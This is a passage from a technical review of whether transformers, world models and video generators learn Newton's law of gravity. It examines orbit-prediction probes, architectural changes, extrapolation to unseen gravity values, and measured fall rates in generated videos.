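*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) also tested three language models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers could not fine-tune these models, so they used a prompt that listed 450 positions of a planet around a sun and gave the force at ten of them. The prompt called the forces "outcomes" and did not explain what they were. Each model had to predict the remaining forces for five solar systems, and most of the predictions were poor. The search then returned F ∝ m₁ for o3 and Gemini, and F ∝ 1/(m₂ − 0.50) for Claude.

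A solver who recognized Newton's law would have found this task easy, even without knowing the masses, because the force times the distance squared is constant along the orbit. In the example prompt, one known force is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵ at a distance of 26.99, so the constant is 0.0212. At the last position the distance is 25.62, so the force there should be 3.23 × 10⁻⁵.

However, the lack of distance in the formulas is weaker evidence than it looks. The force rose by only about 11% within that solar system, but it was about 16 times stronger there than in the weakest of the five. A search for one formula to cover all five systems would therefore tend to find the effect of the masses before that of distance. This part of the study is a small demonstration, with five systems and three models from 2025.

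### Was the force test fair?

A planet's path says almost nothing about its own mass. Newton's second law, F = ma, gives the planet's acceleration as F divided by its mass, so that mass cancels:

a = G M / r²

where M is the mass of the star. A planet a thousand times lighter than Earth would follow the same orbit but feel a thousandth of the force. Since the simulated planets don't affect each other, no amount of orbit data could have told the transformer how heavy each planet was.

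Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this. In the large force test, the fine-tuning data included the true force at two points of every test orbit, enough to work out the unknown constant for that orbit. In the test on the Sun's planets, they rescaled the forces so that the largest on each orbit was 1, which removes the mass. For Earth, whose orbit is nearly circular, the right answer is then an arrow of almost constant length pointing at the Sun. The transformer's failure on this version can't be due to an unknown mass.

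They also trained a new transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, using their common centre of mass as the origin. Here the motion does reveal the masses, because the heavier body stays closer to the centre and the total mass sets the speed of the orbit. The probe result was still poor and the formula search returned F ∝ m₁ / e^r, so hidden masses can't be the whole explanation.

Fine-tuning itself could be the obstacle. The oracle in the force tests was given the state and looked up the forces at the two labelled moments with the most similar states. For the formula search, the researchers also chose test moments that resembled labelled ones. The oracle's success shows that the labels were sufficient for a learner that already had the state. It doesn't show that a transformer that used forces internally would have passed after fine-tuning, and such a transformer would have been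 the more informative comparison. A simpler experiment in the same paper is somewhat reassuring. Models tracked a marker moving along a line of two to five positions, and they did well on the probe when there were few positions and worse as the number grew. A fine-tuned network can therefore score well in at least an easy case.

### Kepler's geometry was enough

The most important alternative explanation is that training did not require the transformer to learn about forces. Vafa and colleagues generated the orbits by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at a given time. A model could have predicted every training sequence by inferring the ellipse from past positions and continuing along it.

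Such a model would have learned more than a list of positions. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats Kepler's step as a real gain in understanding, because Kepler derived the planets' apparent movements in the sky from a compact model of their paths in space. Failing to find Newton's law in a network therefore doesn't show that the network has only memorized shortcuts.

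A Keplerian model could even pass a parameter shift. A planet orbiting a star four times as heavy at the same distance moves twice as fast, but the model could infer the speed from the opening positions and continue the orbit without representing the star's mass. Similarly, a constant-acceleration rule can predict the rest of a ball's fall from its opening positions without being given g.

To test whether a model uses Newton's law or only Kepler's laws, the tester would have to change the forces during the motion. Suppose a planet moves in a circle and its star suddenly loses half its mass. The planet is now moving at exactly the escape speed, so it leaves and never returns. A model that used Newton's law could predict this if it received the new mass, but one that only continued the circle would not. A system of several heavy planets would also work as a test, because their pull on each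 other means their paths are no longer fixed ellipses. Vafa and colleagues ran no such test, so their experiments can't distinguish a good Keplerian model that adapts badly to new tasks from a collection of cruder rules.

### Three changes to the transformer

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) look for the cause in the transformer's design. They identify three assumptions it lacked, and argue that all three are general enough that the network still has to find the law of gravity itself.

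The first is that nearby places are similar, which they call spatial smoothness. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own symbol, as if it were a word. Before training, the symbols for neighbouring bins are no more alike than those for opposite ends of the solar system. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues examined the published transformer with a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers fitted to a known quantity. The probe recovered the bins' coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit drawn with those coordinates broke up into four blurry clouds. Distances would be hard to calculate from such a poor map, let alone their inverse squares, which may explain why even arrows pointing at the Sun came out badly.

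In small experiments on waves, they found that the error of the map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D the number of training symbols. Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. The simplest solution is to drop the bins and give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

Small prediction errors build up from step to step, and with unrestricted numbers the simulated planets soon fell into the sun or flew away. Vafa and colleagues had tried numerical coordinates and found that bins worked better. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues' second change was to add random noise to the past positions during training, so the network learned to recover from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, numerical coordinates gave more accurate orbits than bins at every training set size they tried.

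Neither change produced Newton's law. The third, *temporal locality*, restricts how far back the transformer can look. Newton's law needs very little history, because for a short time step Δt the next position is approximately

r(t+Δt) = 2r(t) − r(t−Δt) − (GM / |r(t)|³) · r(t) · Δt²

where each r is a position measured from the star. The first two terms continue the motion at constant velocity, and the last adds the pull of gravity. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues therefore cut the attention window, the stretch of past positions available to the transformer, from 100 positions to two.

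They then used linear probes to look for forces and for the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse inside the network:

| Window | R² for forces | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network seems to fit an ellipse to the whole record, as Kepler did, when the window is long, and to calculate forces when it is short. Intermediate windows gave intermediate results. The long window also predicted more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many positions is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. Someone choosing between these networks by prediction error alone would therefore pick the one that fits an ellipse.

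### How Newtonian is the short-window model?

Every orbit in these experiments had the same value of GM, the product of the gravitational constant and the star's mass. Two positions don't determine the star's mass, so the short-window model has to store GM as a constant, just as the rule containing 0.102 stores Earth's gravity. Around a star four times as heavy, a model using the old constant would predict only a quarter of the actual pull. The long-window model could in principle infer the heavier mass from the planet's earlier motion, although nothing in its training required it to. The short-window model, which looks more Newtonian inside, might therefore do worse on the orbital equivalent of a Moon test. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned the mechanism would work far outside its training data, but they present this as speculation and did not vary the star's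 mass.

Evidence from probes also has limits. By the formula above, the pull of gravity is roughly a weighted sum of the previous, current and next positions. If a network holds all three, a linear probe could recover the direction and strength of the pull along each axis even if the network found the next position without using the pull. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) makes the more general point that a high R² is possible both when a network organizes its internal numbers mainly around the probed quantity and when that quantity accounts for only a small part of what they contain.

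A probe can completely miss bad predictions, as Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) show in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*. They gave a planner the exact state of a cart balancing a pole, but added noise to its model of how the state changes. Performance fell, yet probes still recovered the state perfectly. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) checked a world model that navigates between two rooms, and a linear probe recovered the agent's position with an R² of 0.998. The model's developers had nevertheless found that it planned less well than a rival whose internal information was no better.

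A stronger test would be to alter the force represented inside the network and check whether the predicted orbit changes to match, as Wang and colleagues did for falling objects. Repeating the fine-tuning test on a short-window model would show whether a network with readable forces learns force tasks more easily. Until these tests are done, the two-position result is a good reason to think that architecture affects what a transformer represents, but weaker evidence that the network uses forces to make its predictions.

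It is also unclear whether the original transformer was Keplerian. Liu calls it Keplerian in the blog post *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* (2026), but acknowledges skipping over the details of the bins. The clear ellipses came from the redesigned network with numerical coordinates, while the original had the blurry map. Liu argues that several world models can fit a single task equally well, and recommends training on more varied motion, including chaotic systems where Kepler's geometry fails. This recommendation is in tension with the conference abstract of *From Kepler to Newton*, which holds that the law "is impossible to learn" without the right built-in assumptions. More varied data might partly replace those assumptions.

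### Building in the laws of motion

*Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues, 2022) had already recovered the law of gravity from orbits, with much more help. It used 30 years of NASA data on the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. Its network calculates an interaction for each pair of bodies from their relative position and applies it to both bodies in opposite directions, as Newton's third law requires. It then adds up the interactions on each body and divides the sum by a number that it learns for that body. By F = ma, the sum plays the role of force and the learned number plays the role of mass.

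The researchers did not specify the formula for the force. After training, they ran a symbolic regression on the part of the network that calculates the interactions, and the best-scoring formula had the form of Newton's law. The network's estimates of the masses were off by 9.1% on average. When they replaced the network's force calculation with the formula and refitted the masses, the error fell to 1.6%.

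The largest errors were for bodies that hardly affect any others. Mercury and Venus, for example, have no moons, so the data contain little information about their masses. The same was true of every planet in the solar systems of Vafa and colleagues.

The success probably had other causes besides the built-in laws of motion. Lemos and colleagues used data from real bodies that pull on each other, and they trained their network to predict accelerations, which are much more closely related to forces than positions are. Their network also had a designated place for the force, so the researchers knew where to look for it, whereas Vafa and colleagues had to fine-tune their network to output a force.

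Even with this help, the network's predicted orbits drifted away from the real ones after several months. The extracted formula stayed accurate for longer, and with the refitted masses it did about as well as Newton's law with the true masses. Lemos and colleagues expect the formula to hold at any scale, even for the motion of galaxies, but they expect the network to be accurate only on inputs like those in its training data.

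## Can a model use a parameter value it never saw in training?

In a parameter shift, a model has to predict motion under gravity stronger or weaker than any in its training data. None of the orbit experiments tested this. The task is easier when the experimenter states the new value, because the model then only has to predict how that value affects the motion and doesn't have to infer the value first.

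### Gravity as an input

Liu and colleagues built Semigroup-JEPA, a world model that takes gravity as a numerical input. Its encoder compresses each video frame into 256 numbers. Its predictor takes these numbers for the last 20 frames, along with gravity and any action, and predicts the numbers for the next frame. To predict further ahead, it uses its own predictions in place of observed frames. The researchers train the encoder and predictor together on five such steps at a time.

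In the simplest tests, a square or triangle gets a single push, then falls, spins and bounces inside a box. Each shape has 8,000 training videos. Gravity is constant within a video but varies between videos, following a bell curve with a mean of 4 m/s² and a standard deviation of 0.5, so almost all values lie between 2.5 and 5.5. The test uses 25 values from −2 to 10, and negative values make the shape fall upwards.

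Other tests involve a thrown ball and robot arms that catch, bounce or hit a ball. In the thrown-ball test, gravity during training has a mean of 9.8 and a standard deviation of 2. The test values range from 0 to 20 and include the gravities of Pluto, the Moon, Mars and Venus.

The main baseline is DINO-WM, which combines a pretrained image encoder with a predictor trained one step at a time. The table gives averages over all test gravities, with position errors for predictions 2.75 seconds ahead.

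| Test | Semigroup-JEPA | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|
| Square, position error | 1.03 m | 2.01 m |
| Triangle, position error | 2.53 m | 2.76 m |
| Thrown ball, position error | 0.076 m | 0.115 m |
| Arm catches the ball | 23.3% | 9.5% |
| Arm keeps the ball bouncing | 23.8% | 17.7% |
| Arm hits the ball into a basket | 30.5% | 27.4% |

With the thrown ball, Semigroup-JEPA predicted position best at 22 of the 25 gravities. LeWorldModel, the earlier model that Semigroup-JEPA extends, did better at the other three, which were all very low. The lowest values tested were 0, 0.62 (Pluto), 1 and 1.63 (the Moon), so LeWorldModel did better at or near the Moon's gravity. DINO-WM predicted the ball's speed better than Semigroup-JEPA at the highest gravities.

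Semigroup-JEPA outperformed DINO-WM at almost every gravity, but its success rate was no more robust to changes in gravity. At the training gravity, the arm caught the ball in 42.3% of attempts with Semigroup-JEPA and 16.0% with DINO-WM. Averaged over all the test gravities, these rates were 45% and 41% lower, respectively.

The arm tests are also weak evidence about the predictor, because the arm doesn't use it. A separate network steers the arm, using the encoder's output and its own gravity input. In the basket task at 13.9 m/s², the arm scored in 61.2% of attempts with DINO-WM and 1.8% with Semigroup-JEPA. At 16.0 m/s², the rates were 0.8% and 58.6%. This reversal appeared in all five repetitions. The task was possible at both gravities, since the arm often scored with one of the two models at each. An average lead of three percentage points means little when success rates vary this much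 between gravities.

### How error can grow with distance

The limit on the error of a single prediction step in free flight follows from a short calculation. A ball's next height and speed are linear in g. If the model's predictions are linear in g too, then so is its error:

e(g) = c + d · (g − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are again the average and standard deviation of the training gravities, c is the error at the average gravity, and d is the extra error one standard deviation above it. Across the training gravities, (g − μ)/σ has an average of 0 and an average square of 1, so the average squared error is c² + d². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard result about sums of products, then limits the error at any other gravity:

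e(g)² ≤ (c² + d²) · (1 + (g − μ)² / σ²)

The second bracket is the *coverage factor*. Liu and colleagues prove the result for a model whose state consists of many numbers, and their corollary for free flight gives the same factor. The factor applies to the squared error, so the error itself grows at most with its square root.

For the falling square, both ends of the test range, −2 and 10 m/s², are 12 standard deviations from the training average of 4. The factor there is 1 + 12², or 145, so the error could be up to 12 times its typical size in training, for example 12 millimetres per step instead of 1. This worst case occurs when nearly all of the training error comes from the slope d. An error that is the same at every gravity would not grow. As σ shrinks towards zero, the factor grows without limit, which matches the fact that the data cannot determine gravity's effect if gravity never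 varies.

Nothing forces a neural network to respond to gravity in a straight line, however. Liu and colleagues also prove that a smooth function can be exactly right at any finite set of training gravities and take any value at another. Suppose a model is right at 3.5, 4 and 4.5 m/s², and add to its prediction a small multiple of

(g − 3.5)(g − 4)(g − 4.5)

This expression is zero at all three training gravities and stays within 0.05 of zero between them, but at 10 m/s² it is 214.5, about 4,500 times its largest size in the training range. Giving a model gravity as an input therefore does not guarantee that it will predict correctly outside that range.

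The limit also fails if the true relation is curved. For training gravities spread evenly from 9.3 to 10.3, the limit on the tangent rule's error on the Moon is about a third of a metre, but the actual error is 43 metres.

Even in free flight, the limit applies only to single-step predictions. When Liu and colleagues compared the two encoders on the falling square, the gap in single-step error stayed below 0.06 on their normalized scale. When the predictors took their own output as input, the gap reached about 0.38 after 20 steps.

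### Encoder or predictor?

The Semigroup-JEPA paper gives conflicting explanations for its model's advantage. The abstract attributes it mainly to the encoder, but the introduction attributes it to the predictor, because replacing a trained encoder with a fresh one and retraining leaves performance unchanged, while doing the same to the predictor makes it worse.

The detailed experiments mostly support the abstract. Liu and colleagues took two trained models, one with a transformer as its predictor and one with a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory forward. They discarded both predictors, froze the encoders and trained new predictors of both types on each encoder. The table shows the prediction errors for the falling square:

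| Encoder's original partner | New recurrent predictor | New transformer predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 1.376 | 1.269 |
| Transformer | 1.555 | 1.453 |

The encoder that had trained with the recurrent network kept its advantage with either new predictor, giving an error about 12% lower. When the true history was restored before every step, so that errors could not build up, this encoder still led to lower errors than DINO-WM's at all 25 gravities, and about 32% lower at gravities of 2 or less and 6 or more.

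Yet the original recurrent model, whose encoder and predictor had trained together, had an error of only 0.380 on what appears to be the same scale. A new predictor on the same frozen encoder had more than three times that error. The encoder may explain why one model beats the other, but accurate prediction also depended on a predictor trained alongside it, which could be what the introduction describes. The researchers trained each model only once, so part of the 12% could be chance.

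### Does the model use the number?

A model can ignore a parameter it is given, so Liu and colleagues tested the predictor with both correct and false values of gravity. They took videos of the square falling at 2, 4 or 6 m/s² and paired them with stated values of 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. The error was lowest when the stated value was correct and generally grew as the stated value moved further from the true one. Since 2 and 6 are four standard deviations from the training average, the model was responding to the number well outside the usual training range.

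The test is too coarse to show that the response was the right size. Suppose the model moves only a fraction k of the way from 4 to the stated gravity, so that it predicts motion at 4 + 2k when the stated value is 6. If the error grows with the distance between the predicted and true gravity, the correct value still gives the lowest error for any k between 0.67 and 2. A model would therefore pass even if its response were about a third too weak or almost twice as strong as it should be. Using stated values that are closer together would narrow this range.

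Liu and colleagues trained the model further on 800 videos at each of four new gravities (0, 2, 6 and 8 m/s²), mixed with 5,000 videos from the original range. Its error at 13 other gravities between 0 and 8 m/s² fell by 13.6% for the square and 20.8% for the triangle. The model had not trained on those 13 values, but they now lay between values it had trained on, which made the test easier. Leaving out the original videos reduced the benefit and made every model tested less accurate on at least one measure near its original training range.

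### Telling the model how gravity acts

Semigroup-JEPA receives the value of gravity but has to learn what to do with it. Wang, Priye and colleagues (2026), in *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models from Imposed Structure*, also specify how the parameter enters the equation. Their models calculate the rate at which a system changes as

rate of change = θ · a(z) + b(z)

where z is the current state and θ is the parameter, such as gravity. The networks learn the functions a and b. For the vertical speed of a ball falling through air, a is −1 and b is the effect of the air. At a new gravity, the model multiplies the same a by a different number. If a and b are both correct for every state the system passes through, the prediction is correct for any value of θ.

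Tests of this approach covered an electromagnetic cavity, a grid of charged particles and a layer of shallow water, using models with only about 9,000 weights. The structured models handled unseen values of gravity and other parameters, while models of the same size without the structure did no better than chance.

In the water simulation, the designers supplied the role of gravity, but the network still had to learn how the force on the water depends on the water's height. In one version the true force grew with the square of the height, and the network recovered the curve. Wang and colleagues compared this network with one that could learn only a straight line. The straight-line network's errors, including those at an unseen gravity, were 6 to 17 times as large for small disturbances of the water and 2 to 5 times as large for bigger ones. Supplying the role of gravity was therefore not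 enough when the rest of the physics was wrong.

The method fails when a parameter enters in a way the designers did not specify, such as the exponent in a power law. Errors were then between 7 and a billion times larger than under training conditions, whereas a comparison model given the missing formula succeeded. The structured model gives badly wrong answers to such questions, although Wang and colleagues describe it as refusing them.

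One objection is that the designers did the hardest part themselves by supplying the equation. In that equation, doubling gravity doubles its effect, so the right response to an unseen gravity comes from the equation's form rather than from the data. Success at a new gravity therefore cannot show that the network discovered what gravity does, and neither could Longa and Henriques' Jupiter video.

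Wang and colleagues list everything they supply. They argue that without some restriction on how a parameter acts, no amount of data from a limited range can determine its effect outside that range. This is a strong reply, because the straight line that Liu and colleagues assume in their limit is also such a restriction. It is sensible for an engineer who needs to simulate water on another planet to build in what physicists already know. But the failure of the unstructured models is better evidence of what networks learn unaided than the success of the structured ones.

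Even this much help may not be enough if gravity never varies in training, because Earth data fix only the sum 9.81a + b, as in the two-term fit to Earth throws. A model with a = −0.5 and an extra −4.9 in b would fit every fall on Earth perfectly, but on the Moon it would give a dropped ball an initial acceleration of 5.7 m/s² instead of 1.62. The designers would have to restrict b as well, for example by requiring it to be zero for a ball at rest, or train the model at a second gravity.

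### Inferring the parameter from throws

In the hidden-mass experiment from *Reference frames are the static limit of a dynamical representation*, the predictors have to infer the parameter from throws. An object in flight spins around its centre of mass, so a hidden weight changes the path of every other point on it. Each throw lasts 0.9 seconds in a vacuum, and the landing error is the distance between the predicted and actual final positions of a reference point on the object. Free flight reveals where the centre of mass is but not how heavy the object is, because objects in a vacuum fall at the same rate whatever their mass.

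The neural network adjusts by comparing the new throw with earlier throws of the same object. It learned faster than the law-based predictor when the hidden weights resembled those in training. But when the weights were heavier or further from the centre than those in training, its error stayed at about 5 centimetres however many throws it saw. This happened whether the training set had no hidden weights, only weights near the centre, or only light weights.

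The throws contained the necessary information, because the law-based predictor improved when given the same number. It starts with 3,000 guesses about how the mass is distributed, simulates every throw under each guess and favours the guesses that fit. It had an advantage over the network because its designer gave it the law of motion, and because its initial guesses allowed the centre of mass to be almost anywhere in the object, so the test weights were within its range.

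The network's failure is easiest to explain for the training set without hidden weights. Every object in that set had uniform density, so the visible shape was enough to predict a throw, and learning from earlier throws would have helped little. The failure is harder to explain for the set with weights near the centre. Those weights could make up 60% of an object's mass and lie 35% of the way from the centre to the edge, which shifts the centre of mass 21% of the way to the edge. The largest shift in the test was also about 21%, from weights of up to 40% of the mass placed up to 53% of the way out. By this rough calculation, the network had trained on some objects with similar centres of mass, though probably few, and it still did not adjust.

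New shapes were less of a problem. On scans of household objects with uniform density, the network's error was 0.7 to 1.1 centimetres after eight throws, close to the law-based predictor's 0.7. But these objects fly much like a simple ball, so neither predictor had much to infer.

### Knowing a parameter and using it

A model that fails to adjust may never have inferred the parameter's value, or it may have inferred the value without using it in its predictions. Tan and colleagues found signs of the second problem with their simulated robot finger. Supplying the true parameters barely improved predictions of a push's effect. The throwing experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations because it measured only the network's predictions of where objects would land.

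Gu and Yan tested whether a network uses evidence about a robot arm by giving it evidence from a different arm. They trained a small network on a simulated arm with many combinations of mass, payload and motor behaviour. The network observes 18 seconds of an arm's past movement and predicts the next 3 seconds under new commands. Its average error was 0.06 degrees with a record of the same arm, 0.27 with no record, and 0.48 with a record of a differently loaded arm. The wrong record made the predictions worse than no record, so the network was using the record. The predictions captured about 90% of the difference in true movement between one arm and another.

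The same type of network did not use the record when it had trained on only one version of the arm. This is consistent with the failure of the throwing network, which had never trained with a hidden weight. In both cases, inferring the parameter would not have improved the network's performance during training. It becomes useful when training conditions vary, and engineers apply this approach when they randomize gravity to prepare robots for new worlds.

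The arm network was also fairly accurate with payloads outside its training range. Its error was 0.085 degrees, about a third higher than the 0.063 degrees for unfamiliar arms within the range. Physics simulators fitted to the same records, which had the law built in, also became 26% to 29% less accurate on these payloads. Most of the network's extra error may therefore reflect a harder test rather than a failure to extrapolate. This doesn't contradict the throwing result, because the arm experiment varied the training conditions more widely and gave the network a much longer record.

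In their review of related work, Gu and Yan describe other work on the same problem. PhysiCalWorld (2026) extracts a description of the local physics from brief exploration and adapts without retraining. CALIPER (2026) checks whether a model uses such evidence, and InfiniteWorld (2026) separates what a model sees from the physics it is used to.

A model can also respond to the wrong part of the evidence. Gu and Yan built pairs of linked mechanisms that look different but move in the same way, and pairs that look identical but differ in density. For networks trained on the mechanisms' exact positions, a record of a different-looking mechanism with the right dynamics cut the error from 0.007–0.034 radians to 0.002–0.005 radians. A record of the same mechanism at the wrong density helped far less.

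Gu and Yan tested four large video models without further training, and none adjusted correctly when the density changed. Three of the four can take an earlier clip as input, and all three showed the opposite pattern, benefiting more from a clip of a mechanism that looked the same than from a clip of one with matching dynamics. Abstract linkages are probably unlike most of these models' training data, so the models might do better with more familiar objects.

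## What gravity do large video generators produce?

Gu and Yan's video models did not adjust to a change in density, but few videos show jointed mechanisms. Falling objects are much more common in the footage that companies use to train video generators. A large generator should therefore at least reproduce Earth's gravity, whether or not it could switch to the Moon's.

In December 2025, Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2025), in *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear*, measured the gravity in videos from six generators. They rendered 75 scenes with a sports ball in mid-air, 0.5 to 4 metres above the ground. Each generator received the first frame and a prompt saying that the ball falls naturally, without air resistance. Tracking software found the moment of impact, and the researchers calculated effective gravity as 2h/t². They repeated every scene with four random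 seeds, the numbers that set a generator's starting noise. The table gives the results in m/s², with model sizes in billions of weights (B):

| Generator | Mean | Median | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 14B | 1.51 | 1.01 | 0.24–10.31 |
| Wan 5B | 1.81 | 1.24 | 0.26–8.26 |
| Cosmos 2B | 1.85 | 1.30 | 0.23–14.18 |
| Hunyuan | 1.97 | 1.15 | 0.23–15.84 |
| Wan 14B | 2.18 | 1.19 | 0.27–59.98 |
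| Veo 3 | 2.27 | 2.08 | 0.28–6.66 |

All six means are much closer to the Moon's gravity, 1.62 m/s², than to Earth's. The paper's introduction gives a wider range, from 0.38 to 2.27 m/s². The 0.38 comes from another model, which made the ball fall extremely slowly even though it received the ball's correct path through the image as guidance.

More detailed prompts did not reliably help. One version stated the ball's diameter and height, the camera's position and a gravity of 9.8 m/s². The mean rose from 1.81 to 2.06 for Wan 5B, but fell from 2.27 to 1.63 for Veo 3 and from 1.85 to 1.25 for Cosmos 2B.

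Thozhiyoor and colleagues also conclude that larger models make balls fall more slowly than smaller ones. Their figures support this for Cosmos, but the medians for the two Wan models are almost the same.

### No fixed metre or second

A slow fall doesn't prove that a generator has the wrong gravity, because a generated video has no fixed scale or clock. Suppose everything in the scene is s times as large as the tester assumes, and the video plays k times too slowly. The gravity in the scene is then

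g = s · k² · 2h/t²

Earth's gravity can therefore look like the Moon's if the video is in slow motion or if the scene is six times as large as it looks. Slow motion is the more plausible explanation, because a basketball in the larger scene would be almost a metre and a half wide. Thozhiyoor and colleagues suggest that slow-motion clips in the training data contribute to the slow falls, but they did not test this.

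The problem of scale remains even when a model has learned to make things fall. In *PISA Experiments*, Li, Michel and colleagues (2025) trained a generator on simulated drops in which the same picture could show a low object nearby or a high one far away, which would take longer to land. Each fall the model generated was consistent with Earth's gravity at some distance and height, so each could be physically correct. But across 128 videos generated from each of 50 pictures, the distribution of fall times was wrong for all 50 pictures.

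Thozhiyoor and colleagues tried to correct for slow motion. They used 30 of their scenes to estimate how much too slow each generator's videos were, which gave factors between 2.1 and 2.8, and sped up the videos of the other 45 scenes by those factors. The mean gravities rose to between 9.4 and 13.9 m/s², but the results still varied widely, from 1.8 to 49 m/s² for Wan 5B. Correcting each scene separately, using two seeds to estimate the correction for the other two, also left a wide spread for most generators.

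These corrections show that no single playback speed explains a generator's results. However, the speed could vary between videos, even for the same scene. Each ball could then obey the correct law at its own video's speed, and a test with one ball per video could not rule this out.

### Two balls in one video

Dropping two balls in the same video solves the problem. If they start from rest at heights h₁ and h₂ and land after t₁ and t₂, then

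h₁ = ½ g t₁² and h₂ = ½ g t₂²

Dividing one equation by the other gives

h₁ / h₂ = t₁² / t₂²

Gravity cancels out of the ratio between two balls' fall times, which depends only on the ratio between the heights they fall from. An error in scale multiplies both heights by the same number, and slow motion multiplies both times by the same number, so these cancel too. A ball dropped from 4 metres should take twice as long to land as one dropped from 1 metre, whether on Earth, on the Moon or in slow motion.

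Thozhiyoor and colleagues rendered 50 scenes with two identical balls at the same distance from the camera. The generators' time ratios deviated systematically from the law. The researchers also measured how long the upper ball took to fall as far as the lower ball fell before landing. The two times should be equal. The table shows the upper ball's delay in frames, at 24 frames per second, with negative numbers when it was faster:

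| Generator | Mean delay | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Wan 5B | −4.2 | −35 to 30 |
| Cosmos 2B | −2.8 | −35 to 23 |
| Wan 14B | 2.2 | −14 to 16 |
| Cosmos 14B | 4.0 | −36 to 30 |
| Veo 3 | 6.7 | −42 to 28 |

The two measurements detect different errors. The comparison over equal distances works even if the slow motion is uneven, because the unevenness affects both balls equally. But two balls sinking side by side at a constant speed would pass it. They would fail the time-ratio test, because at constant speed a ball dropped from four times the height takes four times as long to land, instead of twice as long.

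A generator that always produced lunar gravity would have the wrong value of g but could still follow the law, and it would pass both checks. When two identical balls in one video fall differently, no choice of gravity, scale or playback speed fits both, so the error is in the form of the motion and not just in a constant. The test assumes that both balls start falling together, so a ball that hovered for a few frames and then accelerated correctly would also fail.

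The balls were identical, so the test can't show whether the generators make heavier objects fall faster, although Thozhiyoor and colleagues describe the result as a violation of Galileo's principle that all objects fall at the same rate whatever their mass. The test also can't replace a Moon test, because g cancels and a model that could produce only Earth's gravity would pass.

### A law learned or a constant corrected?

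Thozhiyoor and colleagues then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, for Wan 5B while keeping the model's original weights fixed. They used 100 simulated videos of a single ball falling, and training took about six hours on two graphics processors. The mean effective gravity rose from 1.81 to 6.43 m/s², or 65% of Earth's, although individual results still ranged from 1.24 to 16.64 m/s². A similar adapter raised Wan 14B's mean from 2.18 to 5.51 m/s².

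The adapter also helped in scenes with two balls, although its training data had none. For Wan 5B, the upper ball's mean delay shrank from −4.2 frames to −0.95, and the range narrowed to between −8 and 4. For Wan 14B, the mean delay fell from 2.2 frames to 0.14.

The two-ball result is more interesting than the rise in effective gravity, which could come from making every fall faster. The researchers estimate that Wan 5B's falls took 2.43 times as long as they should have before training and 1.28 times as long afterwards, so the adapter roughly halved their duration. Halving all the times would have reduced the mean delay only to about −2.2 frames and the range to between about −18 and 16. The actual improvement was considerably larger, so the adapter seems to have made the two balls' motions more alike as well as faster.

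The evidence from inclined planes is weaker. The team generated 12 videos of a cube sliding down frictionless ramps at angles from 30 to 75 degrees and reports that the motion looked more realistic with the adapter, but gives no measured accelerations. The cube should accelerate at g sin θ, which is 1.93 times as fast on the steepest ramp as on the shallowest, whatever the value of g. Measuring that ratio would have provided another test independent of scale and playback speed.

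The adapter therefore did more than correct a constant, but it is unlikely to have learned a law in which g can vary, because all 100 training videos used Earth's gravity. The researchers did not test the adapted model on a lunar drop, and it might well produce a faster, more Earth-like fall there too. The work of Le and colleagues has the same gap, because their simulated videos never varied gravity either.

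A video generator trained on falling objects can still get the effect of height wrong. In 2025, Open-Sora outperformed seven other generators, including OpenAI's Sora, after Li and colleagues trained it on 5,000 simulated videos of falling objects. In those videos, objects fell from heights of 0.5 to 1.5 metres, at 1 to 3 metres from the camera. The researchers then tested Open-Sora on drops up to 2.5 metres high and up to 5 metres away.

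The error in fall time roughly doubled, from 0.091 for familiar conditions to 0.187 for unfamiliar ones. Longer falls alone don't explain this, because the longest test fall lasted only 29% longer than the longest familiar one. The overlap between the generated object and the correct one also dropped, from 0.155 to 0.049 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Part of that drop may be unavoidable, because a distant object covers fewer pixels, so a small error in position removes more of the overlap. This was an input-range shift under Earth's gravity, which is easier than a Moon test, but the model still had not learned a general rule for how height affects a fall.

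### Measuring gravity with a known scale

Upadhyay, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldBench*, reduce the problem of scale by including a checkerboard in their videos, and a ruler in the filmed drops. Their software recovered a gravity of 9.78 m/s² from real footage of falling objects. The table shows some of its results for simulated scenes, from a version of the study that includes models accessed in May 2026. The figures are means and standard deviations in m/s²:

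| Generator | Input | Dropped object | Thrown object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 2.5 | Several frames | 10.5 ± 3.9 | 12.5 ± 3.3 |
| Cosmos 2 (2B) | Several frames | 4.3 ± 5.1 | 13.2 ± 4.3 |
| Kling 3.0 | One image | 5.8 ± 2.6 | 4.6 ± 3.7 |
| Runway Gen-4.5 | One image | 1.2 ± 1.2 | 3.1 ± 2.6 |
| Wan 2.2 | One image | 1.2 ± 2.6 | 0.1 ± 1.0 |
| LTX-2.0 | One image | 0.6 ± 0.3 | 2.8 ± 2.4 |

The generators that started from one image mostly produced gravity weaker than Earth's, as in the single-ball test. Kling 3.0 came closest to Earth's gravity among them. Playback speed can't be determined from a checkerboard, so these models may still have been generating slow motion.

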